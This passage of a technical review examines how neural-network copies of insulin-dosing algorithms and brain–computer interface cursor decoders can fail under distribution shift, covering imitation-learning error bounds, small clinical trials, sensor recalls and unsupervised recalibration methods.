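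Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used the neural-network copy in one hotel session of about 20 hours and the original controller in another, in random order, with the same meals and activities in both. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, report time in range as 86.1% with the copy and 87.5% with the original. Rodrigues and colleagues report 87.25% for the original and an adjusted difference of 0.63 percentage points. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the copy and 1.8% with the original. The trial was too small to test formally whether the copy is as good as the original, according to its registry entry, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

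The researchers also ran both algorithms on the same inputs, and the recommended doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. If one algorithm always recommended more, the difference would add up to about three-quarters of a unit a day.

The second system, AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive NETwork), can work without meal information. Its pilot trial tested a miniature network that needs about 1/300 of the previous version's memory. Six adults used it at home for one week and their usual treatment for another. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, with no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports time in range as 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care, and time below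 70 mg/dL as 1.6% and 0.9%, respectively. Six people are too few to conclude much from either difference.

The dose comparisons are a better test of copying than time in range is, but they are incomplete. If AIDANET doses every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day, and the 99% figure doesn't show how far off those doses were. Perfect agreement below 70 mg/dL may have been easy, since a sensible algorithm gives little or no insulin at those glucose levels.

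Training a neural network to copy an existing insulin algorithm removes one kind of distribution shift. The algorithm is a fixed rule, so the output the network should reproduce for a given input never changes. Engineers can also compute that output for emergencies that nobody could ethically induce in a patient. The distribution of inputs, P(x), can still change and cause errors. Even a perfect copy would repeat every mistake of the original. If the original's model does not fit a patient's body, both give the same wrong dose, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

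### How a small copying error can grow

If a copy gives slightly too much insulin at lunch, glucose will be lower by mid-afternoon than the original would have left it, and the copy's next inputs will differ a little from those in its training data. The copy may be less accurate on those inputs, so its next dose may be further off.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total expected costs J over T steps satisfy

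J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The total loss grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because the copy cannot recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) starts with the probability that the first mistake happens at step t, which is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. A copy that never recovers incurs a loss at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying that loss by its probability and summing over t gives roughly εT²/2 when εT is small.

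For example, a copy that gets one five-minute dose in 10,000 wrong would make about 0.03 mistakes a day, or 0.2 a week, if it always recovered at once. If it never recovered, it would average about 4 wrong doses in a day-long run and 190 in a week-long one, so a run seven times as long would have about 46 times as many mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the extra cost grows with the square of T, so no better bound holds in general.

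This argument treats each action as either right or wrong, which fits chess moves better than insulin doses. A copied dose almost always differs slightly from the expert's. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the worst case is more severe for such actions, because the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the system recovers from disturbances both on its own and under the expert's control. Their result covers smooth, deterministic controllers that learn only from recordings of the expert. The proof uses two possible systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings, where the control that suits one destabilises the other.

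I doubt that this worst case describes NAP well.

The proof assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds, but engineers who train a copy in a simulator have the simulator's equations. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that simple copying works when the expert's data are spread out enough, and NAP's simulated days covered a wide range of physiology and behaviour. Neither point removes the difference between the simulator and a real person.

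Developers can also train the copy on the consequences of its own mistakes. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, the copy acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation that results, and the developer retrains the copy with those answers included. If ε is measured in situations that the copy itself reaches, and a single mistake adds at most u to later costs, the bound becomes

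J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

If u stays constant as T grows, the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T. Questioning a human expert this way is slow, but the controller that NAP copies takes 8.3 milliseconds to compute a dose, so it could compute a million in under two and a half hours. A simpler method is to add random noise to the expert's actions while collecting data, so that the data include examples of the expert recovering. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that, in theory, this can make repeated questioning unnecessary.

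### What keeps the errors small

Whether errors accumulate depends largely on what happens to a disturbance once it exists. In a toy model, let eₜ be the difference in glucose between a patient on the copy and the same patient on the original. Each step keeps a fraction a of the old difference and adds a new error δ:

eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + δ.

Starting from zero, the difference after n steps is

eₙ = δ(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1),

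or simply nδ when a = 1. Suppose δ is 0.5 mg/dL and the system runs for a day of 288 steps. With a = 0.95, the difference levels off at 10 mg/dL. With a = 1 it reaches 144, and with a = 1.01 it passes 800, which no patient would survive long enough to record. The summed differences grow in proportion to time in the first case, with its square in the second and exponentially in the third.

The value of *a* depends on both the body and the controller. Insulin wears off, and a controller that detects low glucose gives less of it, so a small overdose partly corrects itself. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that imitation is efficient when disturbed trajectories converge again under both the expert and the copy. The correction is slow in diabetes, though. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start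 working and peaks after one to two hours. Illness or exercise may also change *a*, so a copy that is normally stable could become unstable at those times.

Engineers can also design the original controller to tolerate copying errors. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, first choose the largest copying error they will accept. They then tighten the original controller's limits to absorb that error, much as the predictive shield's threshold includes a margin for forecast error. They calculate the margin for copying error with the same kind of formula as in the toy model. Finally, they derive conditions that guarantee the network's error stays below the maximum. The training examples must cover the possible states densely enough, and there must be a limit on how abruptly either controller's output can change.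 They demonstrated the method on a simulated chemical reactor, which is much better understood than the human body.

Guarantees of this kind need the error limit to hold in every state the controller can reach, so agreement on 99% of doses is not enough. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) acknowledge in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that their sampling-based certificate can fail in a small share of starting states and therefore does not by itself prove that the system stays stable.

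Fixed limits are cruder but do not require anyone to know where the network fails. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a rule-based system in surgical patients that used two such limits. The pump could not exceed three times the preset basal rate, and it stopped insulin when the glucose reading fell below 4.4 mmol/L (79 mg/dL). Limits like these would cap the damage from an overdosing network. They would not help if the network gave too little insulin, and the glucose cutoff works only if the sensor is accurate.

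### What a trial with no severe events rules out

Neither network caused a serious adverse event in its trial. To see how much this proves, suppose severe events occur with probability p in each patient-week, independently. The chance of seeing none in n patient-weeks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In very short trials 3/n can exceed 1, which a probability cannot, so it is better read as a rate of events per patient-week.

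| Trial | Patient-weeks on the network | Upper 95% bound on severe events per patient-week |
|---|---|---|
| NAP | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| AIDANET pilot | 6 | 0.5 |
| AIDANET home trial, if it sees no severe events | 480 | 0.006 |

The NAP trial, with only 15 short sessions, was too small to rule out a rate of almost two severe events per person per week. Nobody believes the true rate is close to that, but that belief rests on the original algorithm's record and how closely the network copies it. For the AIDANET pilot, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the weekly chance of a severe event, compared with 50% from the approximation.

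The last row is a projection for a larger trial that was recruiting in 2026. TrialX's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm* describes three four-week phases on AIDANET for each participant, and DecenTrialz's page on the same trial lists a target of 40 participants, for a total of 480 patient-weeks. Even if no severe events occurred in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one per user every three years. If the true rate were one per user every 20 years, there would be a 63% chance of no severe events in the trial, but about 5,000 a year among 100,000 users.

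The bound also applies only to people and conditions like those in the trial. Both completed trials excluded anyone who, in the previous year, had ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids from lack of insulin) or severe low blood sugar with a seizure or loss of consciousness. NAP participants who needed systemic steroids had to agree to postpone their hotel stay. According to *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, AIDANET users needed a companion nearby who knew what to do in an emergency. These precautions were right for a first trial, but they excluded many of the situations in which a copy would be least well tested.

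### Meals that nobody declares

Most commercial systems still rely on users to announce their meals, and *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrate or skip the entry. For a controller that depends on these entries, an undeclared meal is a distribution shift, because glucose is about to rise even though no meal has been entered.

Detecting a meal from glucose readings takes time. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood glucose, and insulin given in response also takes time to act. In a trial that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues review, glucose averaged 181 mg/dL over the five hours after an unannounced 65-gram meal under model predictive control and 220 mg/dL under proportional-integral-derivative control.

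Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, treat an undeclared meal as a departure from a device's intended use. They turned glucose and insulin records into images and trained a separate neural network for each of five patients to recognise snacks taken without a bolus. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, where guessing would score 50%, which is too low for the detector to trigger insulin by itself. The data contained only 55 snacks, with more than 25 images from each. If images of the same snack ended up in both the training and test sets, the accuracy figures are optimistic.

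It may be better to design the controller for undeclared meals from the start, so that they no longer fall outside the conditions it was built for. AIDANET kept glucose in range 67.7% of the time without meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp study of 16 adolescents who used an open-source system with full carbohydrate entries, with rough ones, and with none. Average time in range ranged from 79.9% to 83.3% across the three modes, although the study was too small to detect modest differences. Another trial, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, adds to AIDANET a meal-dosing module trained by reinforcement learning.

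### Sensors and alarms that are wrong

A controller receives only a sensor's estimate of glucose. If a faulty sensor shows 75 mg/dL when glucose is 150, the reading looks ordinary, but the correct dose for it has changed. This is a shift in P(y|x), the distribution of correct doses given a reading, so a monitor that checks only the inputs can miss it. A network that accurately imitates another controller would make the same mistake, and a rule that stops insulin at low readings would stop it when the patient needs it. A missing reading is easier to notice, unless the software replaces it with the last value, which is plausible but wrong.

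In November 2025 Abbott issued a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors after finding in internal testing that they could give falsely low readings. The company traced the defect to one production line, according to Particle.news' *FDA Issues Early Alert on Certain FreeStyle Libre 3 Sensors*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* that such readings, if undetected for long, may lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. The American College of Physicians' *Alert on continuous glucose monitors* (2025) lists 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by November 14. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and the same seven deaths.

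Neither the FDA nor Abbott attributes these injuries to a learned controller. The FDA describes a danger that arises when people act on wrong readings, and "associated with" does not mean that the fault caused every case. But a closed-loop system that used such readings would be exposed to the same error every few minutes. Falsely high readings would make it give too much insulin. In 2024 Abbott recalled other Libre 3 sensors that could read falsely high, with two reported injuries and no deaths, according to epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024).

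A second measurement can reveal a wrong glucose reading. Fingerstick tests already provide one, but only when someone thinks to do them. In August, the FDA (2026) authorised a worn sensor that tracks ketones as well as glucose. Ketones rise when the body lacks insulin, so high ketones alongside a low glucose reading could warn that something is wrong. This check would be less reliable if a manufacturing defect affected both measurements.

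False alarms from monitors can also cause harm. Some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps wrongly detected a blockage and suspended insulin delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (Newsroom America, 2026).

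### Finding rare failures after release

Some failures are too rare for any trial to find. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports about 3 million affected Abbott sensors and about 60 injuries in the United States. Particle.news says the 3 million sensors were distributed in that country. Those figures give one reported injury for every 50,000 sensors. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 150,000 sensors without a single injury to rule out a rate that high.

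After release, millions of patient-weeks accumulate quickly, but nobody observes them as closely as a trial. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They first have to learn of it, and someone has to suspect the device. If only a fraction r of severe events leads to a report, then n patient-weeks without a report give an upper bound of

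p ≤ 3/(rn).

If only one event in ten is reported, the actual bound is ten times the apparent one. Dosing errors may be especially easy to overlook, because people with diabetes have high and low blood glucose for many other reasons.

The FDA created a category for automated glucose controllers in 2019, when it authorised the Control-IQ algorithm. The rules for this category require clinical data representative of the intended users, and the controller must keep treatment safe if it loses its connection to the sensor or pump. Where the FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must also collect data after release to look for rare adverse events. The loss-of-connection rule does not cover a sensor that stays connected but gives wrong readings.

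Retraining a network creates a new controller, even if its average error stays the same. In *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2024), Boris Kovatchev, who directs the University of Virginia's diabetes technology centre, said that a neural-network version of the artificial pancreas could learn from its wearer's data. The FDA can approve specified updates to a device in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Its December 2024 guidance on such plans for AI devices asks manufacturers to describe each planned change, how they will test it, and what risks it brings. Tests of an insulin network should include rare states because of underspecification, which means that networks with the same average error can behave differently in those states.

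In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift. The request did not itself require manufacturers to monitor anything. If a network was trained to copy an existing controller, the manufacturer could check it fairly cheaply by running the original algorithm on the readings that pumps upload and looking for doses that differ. This could reveal a copying error before anyone was hurt, but it would not detect a falsely low sensor reading, which would affect both algorithms equally.

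## Cursor decoders that degrade as recorded brain signals change

In ordinary use, the signals recorded by electrodes implanted in the brain come to correspond to different intended movements, even without a manufacturing defect like the one in Abbott's glucose sensors. People who control a cursor through an implanted array often have to recalibrate the decoder every day by following prescribed targets, and they can't use the device for anything else while they do this.

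### Why a fixed decoder goes out of date

Many neurons in the motor cortex fire fastest when a person intends to move in one particular direction, called the neuron's preferred direction. The standard model is

firing rate = b + m cos(θ − θₚ),

where θ is the intended direction, θₚ the preferred direction, b the baseline rate and m the strength of the tuning. A decoder's weights reflect the values of b, m and θₚ during calibration, and all three can change.

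If the array moves slightly, an electrode may pick up different neurons with different preferred directions. Wear, cell death and the tissue's reaction to the implant weaken or silence some channels. Learning can change a neuron's tuning, and users also change strategy. Someone whose cursor keeps pulling left may push harder to the right, briefly stop trying, or let it go left, hoping the software will correct itself.

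*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, by Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), measured changes in the brain signals recorded from T5, a man with a spinal cord injury, over 73 sessions in five years. A change in baseline rates pushes the cursor constantly in one direction. One to two weeks after calibration, the median push was 0.79 times the user's maximum effort, which makes control almost impossible. Software can correct this by subtracting a running average from each channel. In one example, this raised R², the share of variation in the intended movement that the decoder predicts, from −0.21 to 0.23. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

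Changes in preferred direction are harder to correct. Wilson and colleagues fitted a new decoder to each session and measured the angles between the decoders' weights. The median angle was 41° for two decoders from the same session and 71° for decoders one to two weeks apart. In one pair of sessions, correcting the averages for an old decoder gave an R² of −0.016, while refitting the weights gave 0.53.

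### Two people with fixed decoders

In *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a decoder is not recalibrated. Two participants, T11 and T5, had paralysis from spinal cord injuries, and each had two 96-channel arrays in the motor cortex. T11 used one recurrent neural network for 15 sessions over 142 days, and T5 used one linear decoder for six sessions over 28 days. They moved a cursor to targets on a screen, so the researchers could assume that they intended to move straight towards the target. The angle error is the angle between that direction and the decoded one.

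T11 had good control for about three months. The median angle error per trial averaged 26.8° in sessions up to day 93 and 88.4° from day 100 onwards, close to the 90° average expected from a cursor moving in random directions. The share of the cursor's speed directed towards the target is 89% at an error of 26.8° and only 3% at 88.4°. T5's error rose from 39.6° in the first three sessions to 58.8° in the last three.

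T11's decoder was trained on data from 18 sessions over 70 days, and T5's on data from a single day. Exposure to more varied signals may have helped T11's decoder last longer, but a comparison of two people with different kinds of decoder is not enough to confirm this.

Both systems already corrected for changes in average activity, so the decline came mostly from other changes, such as shifts in tuning. Among T11's tuned signals, preferred directions had moved by an average of 46.8° during the sessions with good control and 62.4° during the later ones. Control can evidently survive large changes in single channels, presumably because many of those changes cancel out across the array.

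Both declines were uneven. T11's control recovered briefly on day 93 and T5's on day 28, so recalibrating on a fixed schedule would sometimes interrupt a person whose decoder was working well.

### How MINDFUL tracks the decline

Pun and colleagues' monitor, MINDFUL, estimates how well the cursor is working without knowing where the user wants it to go. It has four steps:

1. Take a reference from early use. The researchers used the 20-millisecond moments in the first session (the first two for T5) when the angle error was below 4°.
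2. Reduce the hundreds of recorded signals to five combinations that capture most of their variation.
3. Slide a 60-second window over later activity, one second at a time, and compute the mean and covariance of the signals in each window.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and the window, treating both as Gaussian.

This divergence takes the reference first and the recent data second, the reverse of the earlier glucose example. The score therefore rises more when variability halves than when it doubles.

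To validate the score, Pun and colleagues compared it with the median angle error in the same 60 seconds. They also tried adding the decoder's velocity output, either alone or with its value from 20 milliseconds earlier.

| What the monitor used | Correlation with angle error, T11 | Correlation with angle error, T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural signals | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Decoded velocity | 0.46 | 0.70 |
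| Decoded velocity, current and previous | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Neural signals and both velocities | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Adding the decoder's output made little difference for T11 but helped considerably for T5, whose decoded velocity was more informative than the neural signals. With all inputs included, a linear fit to the score explains about 86% of the variation in T11's error and 52% of the variation in T5's.

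These correlations rest on less evidence than the number of windows suggests. Neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds, and T5's data contain only 84 minutes of control on six days. T11's early sessions were good and the late ones bad, so the number of days elapsed would also give a fairly strong correlation. T5's recovery is a better test of whether the score tracks changes in the signals or only elapsed time. Divergence between sessions generally grew with the time between them, but not when the first three sessions were compared with the last, after control had recovered.

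### When the signals look normal but the cursor is wrong

Like any monitor without access to outcomes, MINDFUL can miss a change in what the signals mean. In a simple model, neural activity is

x = Ev + noise,

where v is the intended velocity and E contains the tuning of every neuron. If the user moves equally in all directions, v has a mean of zero and a covariance of s²I, so the covariance of x is

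s²EEᵀ + N,

where N is the covariance of the noise. Suppose that every preferred direction turns by 90°. The tuning becomes ER, where R is a rotation, and the covariance becomes s²ERRᵀEᵀ + N. Since RRᵀ = I, this is the same as before. The mean hasn't changed either, so the score stays put while the cursor moves at right angles to the intended direction. Adding a linear decoder's velocity wouldn't help, because its distribution is also unchanged. The monitor might still react if the user, seeing the cursor go wrong, began to push differently.

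The tuning of real neurons is unlikely to rotate so uniformly. In both participants, sessions with more similar tuning had a lower divergence (correlations of −0.81 and −0.78), which is probably why MINDFUL worked on these recordings.

The score can also rise while the decoder is working well, for example when someone scrolls down a page and produces mostly the activity for downward movement. MINDFUL generally tracked errors less well when the researchers limited the reference data to one direction. In the target tasks, a window of about a minute was the shortest that averaged out such differences, and everyday use may need a longer one. Still, MINDFUL scores correlated highly with errors in later target tasks when the reference data came from T11 browsing the web.

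Technical faults also raised the score. In 34 of T11's 1,840 trials, the wireless link lost data or the signals jumped to extreme values. Pun and colleagues advise against recalibrating after such events, because the relation between brain activity and intention has not changed. They also found that each user needs a separate alarm threshold. With neural signals alone, the score reached about 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so an alarm set at 1 would never have sounded for T5.

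Pun and colleagues calculated every MINDFUL score from stored recordings. Nobody appears to have published a test that uses the score to decide when to recalibrate a decoder while someone is using it. It is also unclear how well the score would work with an adaptive decoder, because such a decoder could stay accurate while the raw signals move away from the reference. The review *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) still treats the timing of recalibration as an open problem, and most of the later work described here is about how to recalibrate rather than when to do it.

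### Aligning new signals with old dynamics

One way to recalibrate without asking the user for labels is to transform new signals to resemble the old ones and keep using the old decoder. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called NoMAD. It assumes that the activity of many neurons follows a small number of shared patterns, which change over time according to stable rules called dynamics. If so, electrodes that pick up different neurons should still reveal the same patterns.

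On the first day, a recurrent neural network learns to reproduce the recorded spikes and the movement, and a linear decoder learns to predict movement from the network's internal states. On a later day, the learned dynamics and the decoder stay fixed. A small additional network is trained to transform the new signals, along with the layers that connect the fixed model to the recorded channels. This training aims to match the distribution of internal states to that of the first day, using a Gaussian Kullback–Leibler divergence as MINDFUL does, while still predicting the new spikes.

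Karpowicz and colleagues tested NoMAD on recordings from two monkeys. One pushed against a padded box with its wrist to move a cursor, in 20 sessions over 95 days. The other reached for targets with a handle, in 12 sessions over 38 days. They trained on each session and tested on all the others. They compared NoMAD with two older alignment methods, aligned factor analysis and ADAN. Aligned factor analysis rotates a simplified description of the new activity to match the old one, and ADAN uses neural networks to match the distributions.

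| Method | Median R², wrist force | Half-life, wrist force (days) | Median R², reaching | Half-life, reaching (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMAD | 0.91 | 209 | 0.78 | 58 |
| ADAN | 0.65 | 77 | 0.29 | 7 |
| Aligned factor analysis | 0.59 | 45 | 0.17 | 1 |

The half-life is the time it takes for the decoder's signal-to-noise ratio to fall by half. Both of NoMAD's half-lives are longer than the recordings, so they are extrapolations. When sessions were less than five days apart, fixed decoders already performed badly, with a median R² of 0.14 for wrist force and 0.02 for reaching.

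NoMAD's advantage comes partly from starting with a better decoder. In the wrist task, its median R² on the day of training was 0.97, compared with 0.92 for ADAN and 0.75 for aligned factor analysis. Its R² also fell less when the decoder was used on another day.

The monkeys used their own hands, and the researchers decoded the recordings later, so neither monkey saw or corrected the decoder's mistakes. Both monkeys also repeated one practised task. Karpowicz and colleagues caution that learning a new skill could change the relation between shared patterns and behaviour, and that stability is less likely over many months or years.

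### Inferring where the user wanted to go

Wilson and colleagues' method, PRI-T, uses the cursor's path to infer the user's intended target. If a cursor moves unsteadily but persistently towards the top-right corner, the user probably wants something there. PRI-T divides the screen into a grid, typically 20 by 20, and uses a hidden Markov model in which the target's grid position is the hidden state and the cursor's position and decoded velocity are the observations. An algorithm finds the most probable sequence of targets and calculates a confidence level for each moment. The inferred targets become the labels for retraining the decoder, and moments with higher confidence can be given more weight.

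An older method, retrospective target inference, waits until the user selects something and assumes the preceding movement was aimed at it. It therefore provides no labels while the user is reading or hovering over a menu. On recordings of T11 writing emails, browsing and reading, PRI-T generally needed less data than the older method to reach the same accuracy.

T5 used PRI-T for a month without supervised recalibration after the first day. In each session, T5 alternated between three decoders: one retrained by PRI-T, one realigned by factor analysis, and a fixed one with correction for average activity. The PRI-T decoder consistently did best, and its lead grew when tuning had changed most. The factor-analysis decoder performed inconsistently and did no better than the fixed decoder on day 12. The fixed decoder needed 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28, when T5's brain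 activity had presumably become more like that of the first day. The sessions appear to be from the same six days as T5's MINDFUL data.

### Do alignment methods accumulate errors?

When Wilson and colleagues trained a decoder on one of T5's sessions and recalibrated it for another, factor analysis, ADAN and PRI-T did about equally well on sessions with moderate drift, and all three failed when tuning had rotated by more than roughly 90°. This differs from the paper's abstract, which links the five years of recordings to the finding that distribution-matching methods accumulate errors.

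The evidence that errors accumulate comes from a 60-day simulation based on T5's rate of drift. Every unsupervised method failed when it recalibrated the decoder only once, directly from day 0 to day 60. With daily recalibration, each starting from the previous day's result, the cursor took 1.50 seconds to reach each target at the end using PRI-T, about the same as with known targets (1.54 seconds). Factor analysis took about twice as long on average and left the cursor uncontrollable in some sessions.

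A chain of alignments has no way to undo an earlier mistake. If each daily alignment is off by a random angle with a standard deviation of 10°, and the errors are independent, the total after 60 days has a standard deviation of

10° × √60 ≈ 77°.

Target inference can correct itself because the targets stay where they are on the screen. Suppose each retraining removes half of the existing error and adds a new random error of 10°. The standard deviation then levels off at

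10°/√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 11.5°.

The same difference appeared in the toy model of copied insulin controllers, where an error stayed small only if each step removed part of it.

A user who can see the cursor also helps. Even with a poor decoder, they keep steering the cursor until it reaches the target, and those corrections show where the target was. In a stored recording, the user can't react to the decoder being tested, which may explain why PRI-T failed on T5's widely separated sessions but could recover from large errors in the simulation.

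These results do not directly contradict NoMAD's, because Wilson and colleagues did not test NoMAD. They tested factor analysis and ADAN, which both did much worse than NoMAD in the monkeys. Karpowicz and colleagues agree that chaining can hurt, because they found that aligning each session to the previous one worked less well than aligning every session to the first day.

The main disagreement is over whether the first day remains a usable reference. NoMAD depends on this, and the monkey data support it for up to three months. Wilson and colleagues' simulation models steady drift away from the original tuning. The overlap with that tuning shrinks to about 91% of its previous value each day, leaving less than 1% after 60 days, so a method that needs the original pattern has almost nothing left to match. T5's recovery on day 28 suggests that real drift is less steady than this.

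Human recordings may be less stable than those from monkeys, or T5's may be unusually unstable. In the introduction to an analysis of the first 14 participants in the BrainGate trials, which also include T5 and T11, Hahn (2025) still lists day-to-day stability as an open question. The problem may also lie in the mathematics of the methods. When a person moves equally in all directions, the cloud of neural activity can be nearly round, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Aligning its shape may then leave the decoder pointing the wrong way, for the same reason that MINDFUL could miss a common rotation. NoMAD also uses the order in which activity unfolds, which might rule out some of these false matches.

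Karpowicz and colleagues combined NoMAD with the older, selection-based form of target inference in two sessions with T11, and the combination did better than either method alone. Median R² was 0.72 and 0.83 for the combination, 0.66 and 0.79 for NoMAD alone, and 0.46 and 0.67 for target inference alone. NoMAD again started from a much more accurate decoder, and the test covered hours, not months.

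### Testing the methods on the same recordings

Decoders are hard to compare when each group chooses its own recordings and measures. *Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding (FALCON) Benchmark* (Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues, 2024) assembled five datasets so that methods could be compared on the same recordings and measures: two of monkey movement, one of attempted reaching and grasping by a person, one of attempted handwriting, and one of birdsong. Developers get full data from early sessions but only a little from later ones, and a server scores their decoders on hidden recordings. *NeuroLens* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes the monkey finger data as covering 36 days, with three of the test days falling three to four weeks after the last full training day.

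The scores below are average R² on the later sessions of the three movement datasets, using one monkey's data for grasping.

| Method | Monkey grasping | Monkey fingers | Human reach and grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear decoder | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| NoMAD with linear decoder | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| CycleGAN alignment with linear decoder | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Linear decoder trained on full data from the new session | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
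| NDT2, several sessions plus a few new labels | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

NoMAD clearly improved on the fixed decoder in the monkeys but not in the person. The human result is weak evidence against NoMAD, since its scores varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.10, and even a linear decoder trained on full data from the new session gained only 0.05 over the fixed one. NDT2, a large neural network, did much better when given a small amount of labelled data, so a short calibration may be worth the user's time, but its lead also reflects a more powerful model and training on several sessions. A more powerful model didn't help by itself, as a fixed recurrent network trained on one session scored −0.60, −0.07 and 0.09 on the three datasets, worse than the fixed linear decoder on each.

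A method called CORP, tested on the handwriting data, closely resembles target inference. It uses a language model to correct the decoded sentences, then retrains the decoder as if the corrected text were what the person meant to write. CORP cut the share of wrong words to 11%, from 37% with a fixed decoder and language model. A decoder retrained on the full data got 3% of words wrong. According to the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a speech decoder used at home also learns from its own output, but only from sentences that its user has confirmed as correct.

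The FALCON benchmark cannot fully test how well target inference works for cursor control, because its recordings are fixed and no user can respond to a decoder's mistakes. Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues warn that a decoder that scores well on the benchmark may not give users good control, and that users can compensate for some errors that lower a decoder's score.

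## Brain signals a decoder was never trained to recognise

Recalibration keeps a decoder matched to the brain signals of a user who is trying to give a command, but people who live with a brain–computer interface spend much of their time doing other things. A classifier trained on imagined movements of the left hand, right hand and feet has only three possible outputs, so it still picks one of them when the user imagines moving their tongue, daydreams or falls asleep. A wheelchair or cursor may then act on that output.

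In *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026) measured how often a decoder could produce unintended clicks at night. Their participant, a woman almost completely paralysed by ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement, clicked by attempting to tap her fingers. The researchers ran her daytime decoder on 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she was not using the interface, and it produced 245 unintended clicks an hour.

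Their solution was a night-time command that brain activity during sleep rarely resembles. To call a caregiver, she attempted a hand movement during one four-second cycle of her ventilator, rested during the next, and repeated this 10 to 12 times. Over 337 logged nights, false calls occurred on 8% of nights and missed calls on 15%. The command takes about a minute and a half, which is acceptable for a rare call for help but too slow for steering a wheelchair.

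Adding "idle" as an extra class doesn't solve the problem either. *An Algorithm for Idle-State Detection in Motor-Imagery-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (2007) pointed out that idling covers too many kinds of brain activity for anyone to collect representative examples.

### Leaving one movement out

Mulder and colleagues built the first benchmark that tests whether motor-imagery interfaces can reject an imagined movement missing from their training data. These interfaces usually rely on scalp EEG, whose signal is weak and noisy because the electrodes record through the skull. Imagining a movement changes the strength of two rhythms over the motor cortex, mu (8 to 12 Hz) and beta (13 to 25 Hz), and the classifier learns how these changes differ between movements.

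For each user, the researchers trained a network on recordings of three of four movement classes, then tested it on new trials of those three mixed with an equal number of trials of the fourth. They repeated this with each of the other classes left out. A good detector should give higher uncertainty for the class left out of training. This leave-one-class-out design simulates a user who calibrates on some movements and later makes another. It does not cover drift, electrical artefacts or wandering thoughts. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) uses a similar design for epilepsy, with four common seizure types as the known classes and four rarer types as the unknown classes.

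Mulder and colleagues used three public datasets:

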